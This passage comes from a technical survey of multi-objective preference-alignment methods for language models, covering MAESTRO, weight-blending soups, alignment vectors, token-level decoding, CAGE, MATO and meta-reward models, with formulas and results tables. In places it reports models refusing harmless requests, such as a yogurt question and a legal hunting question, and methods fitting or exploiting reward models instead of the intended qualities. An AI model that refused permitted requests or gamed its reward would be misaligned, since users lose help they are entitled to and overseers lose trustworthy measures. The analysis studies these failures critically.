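The printed answers are less impressive than the scores. When a user asks how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten, MOC's answer with all the weight on helpfulness suggests approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food. With all the weight on humour, the answer recommends a really big hat. At equal weights, it recommends enchantments and leather armour and trails off into an invented word. He et al. describe the answers as natural in tone and the equal-weight answer as light-hearted without being less useful, though most readers would probably find that answer neither a good joke nor good advice.

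### MAESTRO: more practice where scores are lowest

MOC is trained equally often on each of its eleven settings, although some may need more training than others. Lee and colleagues tried several distributions of training weights and found, as in the experiments with MO-ODPO, that the best one depended on the task. Drawing weights mostly from the middle of the range produced a full Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but nearly a single point for humour and helpfulness. Drawing them near the ends restored the front for humour and helpfulness.

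An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted score by 0.1 at 80 per cent of the weightings and lowers it by 0.1 at the rest. The average rises by 0.06, so ordinary training favours the change, even though one user in five gets worse answers. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore trains for the worst distribution of weights instead of a fixed one:

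$$\max_\theta\ \min_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w\cdot J(w)\big]$$

The Dirichlet distribution now has one parameter per objective. Raising both parameters still moves the draws towards the middle, but raising only one moves them towards that objective. Each parameter can range from 0.001 to 100.

A round starts with a small test. The algorithm draws eight weightings, writes them into eight prompts and has the model answer. Reward models score the answers, and the algorithm converts the scores into approximate ranks within the batch. The weighted sum of an answer's ranks is its result $R_j$. The algorithm then updates each parameter:

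$$\hat g_i=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j}(R_j-b)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\psi(\alpha_i)+\psi(S)\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-0.1\,\hat g_i}$$

Here $b$ is the average result in the batch and $S$ is the sum of the parameters. The digamma function $\psi$ centres the second bracket on zero, so the bracket is positive when a draw gave objective $i$ more weight than usual. If such draws gave poor results, $\hat g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ rises.

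To see the size of a step, suppose both parameters are 1, their starting value, which makes the second bracket $\log w_{j,i}+1$. Four draws have equal weights and a result of 0.4. Two draws at (0.9, 0.1) and two at (0.1, 0.9) have a result of 0.6. Then

$$\hat g_1=\tfrac18\big[4(-0.1)(0.307)+2(0.1)(0.895)+2(0.1)(-1.303)\big]\approx-0.026$$

and $\hat g_2$ is the same. Both parameters rise to about 1.0026, which makes equal weights very slightly more common. One pass through the 30,000 training prompts of BeaverTails gives more than 400 rounds, so such steps can add up if the middle stays weak.

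The rest of the round is ordinary PPO training. The algorithm draws 64 weightings from the updated distribution, the model answers 64 prompts, and PPO makes answers with high weighted scores more likely. This stage uses the raw scores and the usual KL penalty. The next round starts with the improved model.

However, a low weighted score does not always mean that a setting needs more training. In the wedding speech example, the best attainable score is 1 at either end but only 0.5 with equal weights, because no answer is both very funny and very helpful. The middle would seem undertrained even if the model were perfect there. To tell hard settings from undertrained ones, the algorithm would have to compare each score with the best attainable one, and finding that would require training a separate model for each weighting. Lee and colleagues found that scores were lowest near the middle and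 that the algorithm concentrated there. They regard this as the desired behaviour and call the update a heuristic.

The researchers tested the benefit of MAESTRO's moving distribution by replacing it with three fixed ones. On Anthropic-HH, MAESTRO did modestly better than all three on the harmlessness-helpfulness pair and substantially better on the humour-helpfulness pair. Of the three fixed distributions, the one that did best on the first pair did worst on the second.

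### What MAESTRO achieved and what it cost

Lee and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for every method. The table shows training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, and results averaged over five runs. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge specialist models, while Panacea is the single model with a small add-on whose theory appeared earlier.

| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Lowest weighted score, same pair | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
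|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 101.94 | – | – | – |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.717 | 0.315 | 4.464 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.603 | 0.024 | 4.547 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.475 | 0.407 | 6.976 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.790 | 0.293 | 5.540 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.590 | 0.760 | 8.867 |

The differences in training compute mostly reflect the number of training runs. MORLHF needed eleven runs, Rewarded Soups two and MAESTRO one, however many weightings users later choose. He and colleagues also trained MOC on a single graphics card, using about as much compute as one ordinary RLHF run, but they don't report training hours.

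MAESTRO's clearest advantage in quality is its lowest score across the reward weightings, which is almost twice that of the next best method. Its claim to match or exceed MORLHF has less support, because Lee and colleagues compare the two only in plots. On summaries of Reddit posts, where quality was traded against faithfulness, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 and that of Bone Soups was 1.470, a difference far smaller than the variation between repetitions. MAESTRO's lowest weighted score on that task was the second worst of the five methods measured. The two summarisation rewards barely conflict, so the training had little to improve.

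Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B, but the points on its front stayed bunched together even after four passes through the data. The original team had trained all the parameters of a different model for longer, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a small add-on. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference in set-up rather than to the method. Even so, it means that a published result on one model may not carry over to another.

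In one printed example, a user asks MAESTRO, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, rabbits and larger game such as elk and bear. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that hunters should check local laws and carry the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

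The middle answer is a compromise, unlike MOC's advice about the crocodile. But raising the setting to 0.5 adds only a sentence of caution, while raising it from there to 1 replaces the whole answer with a refusal. A user who wanted stricter safety advice would have to find where between 0.5 and 1 the refusals begin. Hunting is also legal in many places, so a refusal here is unhelpful and prevents little harm.

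### Different judges and different objectives

To test whether the methods had only learned to score well on the reward models used in training, Lee and colleagues rescored the existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH. RiC's front shrank sharply and fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. RiC learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted those models rather than the qualities they were supposed to measure.

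The new scores revealed a fault that affected every method on Anthropic-HH. When harmlessness had a high weight, the models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful, as the more reliable test. MOC's harmlessness results are also in doubt because He and colleagues used Anthropic-HH prompts and a harmlessness model of the same type, and did not rescore the responses with a different one.

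"Humour" also has an unusual meaning in these experiments. The reward comes from a classifier that separates humorous from serious text. As Lee and colleagues use it, the classifier favours short, casual replies over long explanations. They prompt the model to keep it brief and ask quick clarifying questions or add playful asides. Much of the measured trade-off between humour and helpfulness may therefore be a trade-off between short and detailed answers.

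These written descriptions helped with control. When Lee and colleagues removed them and left only the percentages, the model covered less of the range near the ends. The descriptions also let the researchers test models on objectives absent from their training. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness received instructions about humour and helpfulness, and another was tested the other way round. Each covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model did with the same prompts.

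This is close to the missing comparison with simply asking a model for what one wants. It suggests that training teaches a general skill of following percentages. However, the base model was a Llama-2-7B from 2023 that had been trained only to imitate answers, without preference training. A current assistant might follow the same percentages much better, so the factor of four to five does not measure the advantage over standard preference training.

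Sharing one model between weightings also made the KL penalty too strong. A specialist receives its reward at full weight. In a model for two objectives, behaviour that stays the same at every setting receives each reward at an average weight of one half, while the KL penalty keeps its full strength. Lee and colleagues prove that halving $\beta$ corrects this imbalance for a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on the weights. Halving $\beta$ improved MAESTRO's fronts on Anthropic-HH, which suggests that the model still responded only partly to the weights. However, they also doubled the limit on how far the model could move from the reference, which may explain some of the gain.

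### Two kinds of success

MOC and MAESTRO each use a single model, and both beat RiC. MAESTRO aims for the highest possible weighted score at the user's weights, while MOC also aims to bring the scores close to the requested vector, so a model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

For a wedding speech with a weight of 0.6 on humour and 0.4 on helpfulness, the ideal weighted-sum model at $\beta = 0.1$ averages 0.83 for humour and 0.15 for helpfulness, a ratio of more than five to one. A user who expected three to two would think the control was broken. A model that wrote the string of jokes 60 per cent of the time and the plain outline 40 per cent would match the weights exactly, but MAESTRO's training would count this as a worse result because the weighted score would be 0.52 instead of 0.56.

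Whether MOC matches the vector is unclear. For language models, He and colleagues report order, spread and hypervolume, none of which measures the distance the penalty is supposed to reduce. They show a close match in the fisherman simulation, where the two yields have natural units. Lee and colleagues report weighted scores but no rank correlation, and they discuss MOC without testing it. Both studies report hypervolume, their only shared measure, but with different reference points.

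MOC without its penalty and MAESTRO are both conditioned models trained on a weighted sum, but MAESTRO uses different weightings and fuller instructions. He and colleagues found that MOC without the penalty often put results in the wrong order. If MAESTRO keeps its eleven results in order, its weightings and instructions can replace the penalty. If it does not, users will sometimes get less of a quality after asking for more, despite the high weighted scores. Lee and colleagues could check the order by calculating Kendall's tau for the results they already have.

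## Experiments that combine models or steer each token during use

A conditioned model such as MAESTRO learns all its objectives together, so adding one later means retraining the model. Other methods keep the objectives separate during training and apply the user's preference weights afterwards. They can apply these weights to the model's parameters or next-token probabilities, or through a reward that guides generation or a second model that edits the finished answer.

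### Averaging the parameters of specialist models

The simplest way to combine models is to average them. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one specialist for each objective by reinforcement learning, all from the same starting model, and then computed

$$\theta(w) = w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_n\theta_n$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of specialist $i$. If a parameter is 0.20 in the humour specialist and 0.10 in the helpfulness specialist, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make it 0.17. The blend has the size of a single model and writes at normal speed, although every weighting in use needs its own blend in memory.

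A neural network is not linear, so nothing guarantees that averaging parameters also averages behaviour. Rame and colleagues state what they assume. If $R_k(\theta)$ is the average reward on objective $k$, then for every objective and every weighting

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is what a provider would get by sending each request to one specialist at random, with the weights as probabilities. The inequality therefore requires only that blending the specialists be no worse than this random choice. Rame and colleagues also make a stronger assumption, that the blends cover the whole Pareto front.

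Both are plausible when the specialists have moved only a short way from their common starting point. Over short distances, log-probabilities change almost in proportion to the parameters, which gives

$$\log\pi_{\theta(w)}(a|h) \;\approx\; \sum_i w_i\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a|h)$$

for a next token $a$ after the text $h$. Blending then imitates the token-by-token product of specialists. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, and Rame and colleagues note that blending fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

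Rame and colleagues' own tests on language used LLaMA-7B and five tasks with two reward models each. On all five, the blends scored above the straight line between the specialists, so they beat a random choice between the specialists. They also matched a model trained on the even mixture of both rewards. On two summarisation tasks, the researchers traced the full MORLHF front and measured the area that each front left uncovered, where lower is better. The blends scored 0.367 and MORLHF 0.340 on news articles, while on Reddit posts the blends scored 1.176 and MORLHF 1.186. On the other three tasks, however, both reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in how they had been built, and specialists trained on such similar rewards are easy to blend.

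Results are mixed on harder trade-offs. He and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups made only one ordering error when trading harmlessness against helpfulness. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give it a controllability score of 0.84 on a similar trade-off in *Bone Soups*. Their scores match the share of pairs in the right order, so 0.84 would mean nine errors in 55 pairs.

### Training the ingredients on mixed rewards

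Xie and colleagues use a toy example to show why a blend can miss the Pareto front. The "model" has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards are

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their even blend is (2, 0). The best model for equal weights is (2, −0.6), which has a weighted reward of −2.6 compared with −3.5 for the blend. The blend does worse because averaging doesn't account for the second objective being four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first. A good compromise keeps $y$ closer to the value that is best for the second objective.

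The blend scores −2 and −5 on the two objectives, while the lottery would average −4 and −10, so Rame and colleagues' inequality holds. But the point (1.6, −0.26) scores about −1.96 and −4.13, which is better on both objectives, so a blend can beat the lottery without being on the front.

Bone Soups changes what goes into the blend. Each ingredient trains on a mixture in which one objective dominates. With two objectives, the mixtures are

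$$h_1 = b\,r_1+(1-b)\,r_2, \qquad h_2=(1-b)\,r_1+b\,r_2$$

With $b=0.6$, the two models being combined are at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). An equal blend of them is at (2, −0.58), and its weighted reward is less than 0.001 below the best.

Since the ingredients already contain a trade-off, the system has to convert the user's weights into blending coefficients:

$$\lambda_1=\frac{w_1-(1-b)}{2b-1}, \qquad \lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$$

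A user who sets $w_1=0.6$ gets the first ingredient alone. A user who sets $w_1=1$ gets three times the first ingredient minus twice the second, which is well outside the range between them. In the toy example, this gives (1, 0.06), where the first reward is −0.87, while the ordinary specialist at (1, 1) gets the maximum of 0. Mixed ingredients can therefore improve results in the middle of the preference range but worsen them at the ends. A larger $b$ reduces the problem. With $b=0.8$, the coefficients for $w_1=1$ are only 1.33 and −0.33. Xie and colleagues tried $b$ values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the training steps and continued with whichever gave the highest hypervolume.

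They compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, with "order" in the table standing for their controllability score:

| Method | Helpful–harmless, hypervolume | Order | Helpful–humorous, hypervolume | Order | Summaries, hypervolume | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
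| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Bone Soups has the best Pareto front on the two dialogue tasks, and its settings are perfectly ordered on all three tasks. The Rewards-in-Context front covers more area on the summarization task, but only six of the method's eleven settings lie on it.

Mixed rewards may not explain the whole lead. After blending, Xie and colleagues push the parameters 10 to 50 per cent further from the starting model, choosing the amount on validation data. This extrapolation can raise rewards by itself, and Rewarded Soups could use it too. The gains were more modest in question answering with T5-large, a smaller and older model. Hypervolume rose from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality against relevance and from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness against relevance, but the order score was slightly worse on two of three trade-offs. The results also depend on converting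 the user's weights before blending. When Xie and colleagues blended the models trained on mixed rewards using the raw weights, the result on factuality against completeness was worse than with Rewarded Soups. Reward models and GPT-based judges did all the scoring, without human raters.

### Adding and subtracting alignment vectors

Because the weights sum to one, the formula for Rewarded Soups can also start from the common model $\theta_0$:

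$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+\sum_i w_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

Each bracket is the change that one round of preference training made. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, call such a difference an alignment vector and let its coefficient be any number:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda v, \qquad v=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_0$$

A coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, 1 gives the fully aligned model, and a negative number moves the model in the opposite direction. *MEAV*, the later version of the work, by Shahriar, Qi and colleagues, contrasts alignment vectors with Rewarded Soups, which it describes as typically a fixed blend. The two formulas are the same when the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, but alignment vectors also allow coefficients outside those limits.

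Shahriar and colleagues used the vectors to control how expert an answer is. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 38,000 medical, financial and legal questions, each with an expert answer, a generic answer and a polite refusal to advise. They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a variant of DPO to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to refusals. GPT-4 sorted newly written medical answers as follows:

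| Setting | Expert | Generic | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Prompt asking for a generic answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Prompt asking for a refusal | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| Vector at 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Vector at −0.7 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Vector at −1.2 | 5% | 20% | 75% |

In this direct comparison, the vector was more effective than a written prompt at producing refusals. The original model already gave expert answers nine times out of ten, so most of the control comes from negative settings, which reverse the training. Settings in the middle of the range are unreliable. At −0.7, a user who wants general health information gets a refusal two times in five, whereas prompting for a generic answer produced no refusals. The samples also look small, because every share is a multiple of 5 per cent, which is consistent with 20 answers per setting.

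The medical vector also affects answers about finance and law. When Shahriar and colleagues set it to −1.2, the refusal was the most probable of the stored answers for 77 per cent of financial questions and 74 per cent of legal ones. The training seems to have taught a general level of expertise, with little specific to medicine. Estimates of the other side effects differ between the two versions. The 2024 version gives a range of 18 per cent for helpfulness and 12 per cent for safety, while *MEAV* gives 11 and 1. The smaller figures fit the medical vector, but with the legal vector at −1.4, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the safe answer fell from 58 to 49 per cent.

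Shahriar and colleagues added all three vectors with different coefficients to control the model's behaviour in each subject separately. They tried 9,261 combinations and reached 22 of the 27 possible patterns, such as expert in law but silent on medicine and finance. A pattern counted if the desired behaviour was the most common of the three, so refusals in 46 per cent of medical cases were enough. In the paper's printed examples, models trained for one pattern showed the desired behaviour in at least 90 per cent of cases. The coefficients are also hard to interpret. For example, one setting made the model a legal expert with a coefficient of −0.2 on the legal vector. A provider could offer stored patterns, but users could not sensibly choose the coefficients themselves.

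Shahriar and colleagues calculate that the search takes 155 hours and is 12 times faster than training 27 models at 72 hours each. The 155 hours don't include training the three vectors. If each vector also takes 72 hours to train, the search and training together are about five times faster than training the 27 models.

### Mixing the specialists' next-token probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions at every token:

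$$\pi_w(a|h)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(a|h)^{w_i}$$

MOD adds up the specialists' weighted token scores, as MAH-DPO does with the scores from its output heads. It avoids parameter averaging's assumption that the network is linear, but like other token-by-token rules, it can make compromise answers too rare.

This worked example uses the wasps' nest again. We assume that the answer so far is "To deal with the nest," and that only three next words are possible. The specialists' probabilities are invented.

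| Next word | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spray | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| wait | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| call | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, "spray" gets $0.70^{0.8}\times0.05^{0.2}\approx0.413$. The other two words get 0.224 and 0.143. Dividing each by the total of 0.780 gives the fourth column. With equal weights, "wait" becomes the most probable word, although neither specialist ranks it first. Multiplication favours words to which both specialists give a reasonable probability. An ordinary average would give "spray" 0.375 and leave it the most probable word, even though the harmlessness specialist gives it only 0.05.

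This precision makes generation slower, because every specialist has to process every token. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD with two objectives and 0.05 for methods that run one model. The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that the extra computation improves reward only slightly, since MOD's hypervolume was within 0.03 of Rewarded Soups' on all three tasks. However, MOD kept every pair of settings in the right order on the helpful–harmless task, where Rewarded Soups made its ordering errors. Averaging parameters, as Rewarded Soups does, is therefore a usable approximation for control, but it sometimes fails.

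### A reward model that scores each token

MOD needs a full specialist for each objective. Another approach leaves the main model frozen and lets a reward model, often a smaller one, influence each token. An ordinary reward model scores only complete answers. An autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, and the probability it gives a token serves as that token's score. GenARM, an earlier method, trains one for each objective. PARM, published by Lin and colleagues in 2025, trains a single one that takes the user's weights as input:

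$$\pi(a|h)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|h)\;\pi_R(a|h,w)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the frozen model and $\pi_R$ is the reward model. With $\beta=1$, if the reward model gives "wait" twice the probability of "spray", the odds of "wait" over "spray" double. PARM is a conditioned model that runs beside the main one. It needs two passes per token, regardless of the number of objectives, while GenARM needs one for the main model and one for each objective.

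The best measurements of running time come from a paper proposing a rival method, *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reproduced PARM, GenARM and MOD from the published code, using Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF. PARM took 14.3 seconds per prompt and GenARM took 22.3. Their trade-off fronts were of similar quality, with hypervolumes of 103 for PARM and 111 for GenARM. The main advantage of both methods is that they can use small reward models to guide a larger model without training it. When the same seven-billion-parameter reward models guided Alpaca-65B, hypervolume rose to 222 for PARM and 262 for GenARM.

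### Objectives as players in a game

Chen and colleagues object to adding up the objectives' scores, because a sum can hide conflicts between them. Their method, CAGE, borrows a model from economics in which several employers pay one shared worker. The language model is the worker and each objective is an employer, or player. At every token, player $j$ offers an incentive $y_j(a)$ for each of the 50 most probable candidates. The offer must lie between zero and $w_jq_j(a)$, the user's weight times the objective's score for that candidate. The language model responds to the total:

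$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j y_j(a)\Big)$$

Each player chooses its offers to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(w_jq_j(a)-y_j(a)\big)$$

Each player gains when tokens that score high on its objective become more probable, but it has to pay what it offered. An algorithm recomputes each player's best offers in turn until the offers stop changing.

Suppose the frozen model gives each of two candidate words a probability of one half. Both objectives value the first word at 0.5 after weighting and the second at 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1, as in the experiments. Adding the scores gives the first word a total incentive of 1 and odds of about 22,000 to 1. In the game, each player offers only about 0.061, and the word's probability settles at 77 per cent. If one player held the entire value of 1, it would offer 0.195 and the probability would be 88 per cent. Each player offers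 less because the other also contributes, which economists call free-riding. As a result, two objectives that agree support a word less strongly than a single objective with the same total value would.

A theorem by Chen and colleagues implies that the only features of the objectives that affect the outcome are their number and weighted total, but the example contradicts it. If the two players value the first word at 0.9 and 0.1, the total is still 1, but the probability rises to 86 per cent. The proof treats a term as constant although it varies with the token probabilities. Users who divide a weight between two similar objectives can therefore weaken their joint effect.

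| Method, on Alpaca-7B | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114 | 0.513 | – |
| GenARM | 111 | 0.506 | 22.3 |
| PARM | 103 | 0.502 | 14.3 |
| CAGE | 261 | 0.795 | 67.0 |

CAGE's hypervolume is 129 per cent higher than MOD's, and its weighted score is 55 per cent higher. These leads are large, but smaller than the gains of over 200 and 150 per cent that Chen and colleagues claim. They call the method training-free, but it uses GenARM's trained reward models. It also applies them at a different strength, because dividing by $\tau=0.1$ multiplies every incentive by ten before the game scales it down. Part of the lead may come from this change, and running GenARM at several strengths would show how much.

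CAGE's advantage over GenARM nearly disappeared with three objectives. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, over 31 weightings of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, CAGE's hypervolume was 7.26 and GenARM's was 7.17, although CAGE took three times as long. CAGE was clearly better when the user traded helpfulness against humour and worse when helpfulness had no weight.

### Rewards from the model's own response to a prompt

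All the methods so far require training for each objective. MATO requires none. Luo and colleagues describe each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and compare the model's predictions with and without that description $c_k$:

$$\hat r_k(a|h)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(a|h,c_k)}{\pi_0(a|h)}$$

A token scores well if the description makes it more probable. Using these scores as rewards gives the product of the prompted predictions, each raised to the power of its weight. MATO therefore has the same core rule as MOD, but uses prompts instead of trained specialists.

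MATO then changes the weights while the model writes. It adds up each objective's scores over the text so far, $\hat R_k$, and gives more weight to objectives that have fallen behind:

$$w_k^*\;\propto\;w_k\,\exp\!\big(-\hat R_k/\tau\big)$$

Suppose a user who asks about quantum entanglement sets expertise to 0.8 and accessibility to 0.2, and $\tau$ is 1, as in the experiments. If the expertise score is one point ahead, the working weights become 0.60 and 0.40. With a lead of 1.39 they are equal, and with a lead of 3 they are 0.17 and 0.83, almost the reverse of the request. The user's weights thus have the same effect as a fixed difference in scores. This difference could matter very little in a long answer, where the scores add up over hundreds of tokens.

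MATO then multiplies the result by the model's predictions under one prompt that contains all the descriptions and the original weights, so that the user's request still influences the output. To strengthen that influence, it runs 80 small updates that move the probabilities further from those of the unprompted model.

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests, each with four equally weighted preferences. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference.

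| Method | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, worst preference | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, worst preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 2.34 | 3.36 | 2.04 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.97 | 2.96 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 4.03 | 3.10 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 4.08 | 3.22 |

OPAD also adjusts token probabilities, but it treats all the preferences as one combined prompt. Stating the preferences in the prompt accounts for more than four fifths of MATO's gain in the average score. The changing weights account for only a small part of the rest. In a test with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, removing them lowered the score for the worst-scoring preference from 1.87 to 1.80.

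This test used equal weights, so it barely tests control. To test that, Luo and colleagues varied the balance of humour and helpfulness in six steps on Qwen3-8B and plotted the reward scores. When they wrote the weights into an ordinary prompt, the answers scored well but were unevenly spread along the front. MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD, which all need training, gave smooth fronts with lower scores, and some of their answers exploited weaknesses in the reward models. MATO combined high scores with a better spread than the other training-free methods. Luo and colleagues judge the spread from the plot and give no rank correlation. Even so, the result suggests that a current model responds quite well to a request for more humour but is less good at distinguishing 60 per cent from 80.

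### Editing the finished answer

A provider needs a model's parameters to average them, and its next-token probabilities to steer them. Many commercial models expose neither in full. *MetaAligner*, by Yang and colleagues (2024), works on finished text instead. A first model writes an answer $y$ to the request $x$. A second model then reads the request, the answer and a list $c$ of named objectives, and writes a revised answer:

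$$y' \sim \pi_{\text{edit}}(\,\cdot\mid x, y, c)$$

The first model can be any system that returns text. Users control the edit by naming objectives, which is less precise than setting weights. They can ask for more humour and more harmlessness, but not for a seven-to-three ratio between them.

The editor also has to supply whatever the draft lacks. If the first model only recommends a pest controller and the user wants a more helpful answer, the editor has to write the instructions for removing the nest. A small editor may make a strong model's answer friendlier but introduce errors when it adds facts.

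### Storage, delay and new objectives

The table assumes $n$ objectives. A pass means running one model once to predict the next token.

| Method | Models to keep | Work for each answer | Adding an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | $n$ specialists | One pass per token, after blending | Train one specialist |
| Bone Soups | $n$ mixed ingredients | One pass per token, after blending | Retrain every ingredient |
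| Alignment vectors | One model and $n$ vectors | One pass per token, after adding | Train one vector and search for coefficients again |
| MOD | $n$ specialists | $n$ passes per token | Train one specialist |
| PARM | Main model and one reward model | Two passes per token | Retrain the reward model |
| CAGE | Main model and $n$ reward models | $n+1$ passes per token, and solving the game | Train one reward model |
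| MATO | One model | $n+2$ passes per token, and 80 updates | Write a description |
| MetaAligner | Main model and one editor | A second complete answer | Write a description |

Adding a new objective is less convenient with Bone Soups than with Rewarded Soups, because each model it combines is trained on a mix of all the rewards. Methods that accept a written description are the easiest to extend, but how well they handle a new objective depends on what the model has already learned about the words in the description.

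At the speeds that Luo and colleagues measured, a 300-token answer takes about 15 seconds from a single model, 36 from MOD and 48 from MATO. MATO's time of 0.16 seconds per token falls slightly if its passes run in parallel. MOD and MATO can show text as they generate it. MetaAligner would finish in about 30 seconds if its editor were as fast as the single model, but it would show nothing for the first 15.

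## Experiments with meta-reward models that learn the weights

Methods that accept weights require users to choose them. Few people could say whether they want helpfulness set to 0.63, but most can pick the better of two answers. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in the DeepMind research plan *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gave a similar reason for learning rewards from people: users understand their own goals only implicitly.

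A few choices can narrow down a weight considerably. In the wasps' nest example, suppose a user prefers the instructions with safety warnings (0.85 for helpfulness, 0.60 for harmlessness) to the full instructions without caveats (0.91 and 0.39). The user's weight on helpfulness must then be below 0.78, because above that the full instructions have the higher weighted sum. If the user also prefers the version with warnings to the outline (0.70 and 0.75), the weight must be above 0.5. A third question, comparing the outline with the bare recommendation to call a pest controller, would add nothing, because every user with a weight between 0.5 and 0.78 prefers the outline. Real users are less consistent than this, so most methods treat each choice as evidence about the weight, not as a strict limit.

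### Several meanings of "meta"

The term "meta-reward model" has no agreed meaning. The "meta" comes from meta-learning, in which one learning process improves another, usually so that a system can learn a new task from a few examples. Meta Reward Modeling applies this to users, learning how to fit a new person's preferences quickly. Meta-Aligner uses a second network to set weights while the language model trains. It is different from MetaAligner, which edits finished answers.

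MetaRM has a similar name but does not personalise anything. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, address a problem that arises during RLHF. As training changes the language model's answers, a reward model that learned from older answers starts to give the new ones nearly equal scores. MetaRM corrects this in two moves:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_R(\theta')$$

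Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $J$ increases as the model's scores for new answers to the same prompt spread further apart. The first step makes a trial change to $\theta$ that spreads those scores out. The second computes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the old comparisons using the trial parameters, then uses that loss to update the original ones. In effect, old comparisons count for more if they help the model tell the new answers apart.

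Dou and colleagues alternated this procedure with PPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, without collecting new labels. After three rounds, human raters preferred the trained model's answers on 69 per cent of helpfulness prompts and the starting model's on 2 per cent. After the fourth round, they preferred the starting model's answers on 12 per cent, although the reward was still rising. The method can therefore keep a reward model reliable for longer, but it still produces one reward for all users.

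### Meta Reward Modeling: learning where to start

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, start from a shortage of data. A reward model trained on one person's few comparisons overfits, while a model trained on everyone's comparisons loses what is particular to each person. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), gives user $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

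All users share the base reward functions $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_i$ are personal. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had already used this design, but it learns each user's weights separately. MRM also learns a common starting point $w_0$, from which a few comparisons should be enough to learn a user's weights.

Training finds whichever base functions best predict choices, rather than using named objectives such as helpfulness or humour. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

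One round of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws two users and splits each one's comparisons, 10 per cent for adapting and 90 per cent for checking.
2. In the inner loop, each user's weights start at $w_0$ and take one gradient step on the first part.
3. The algorithm measures how well the adapted rewards predict the choices in the second part.
4. In the outer loop, it changes $w_0$ and the base functions so that predictions after adaptation improve.

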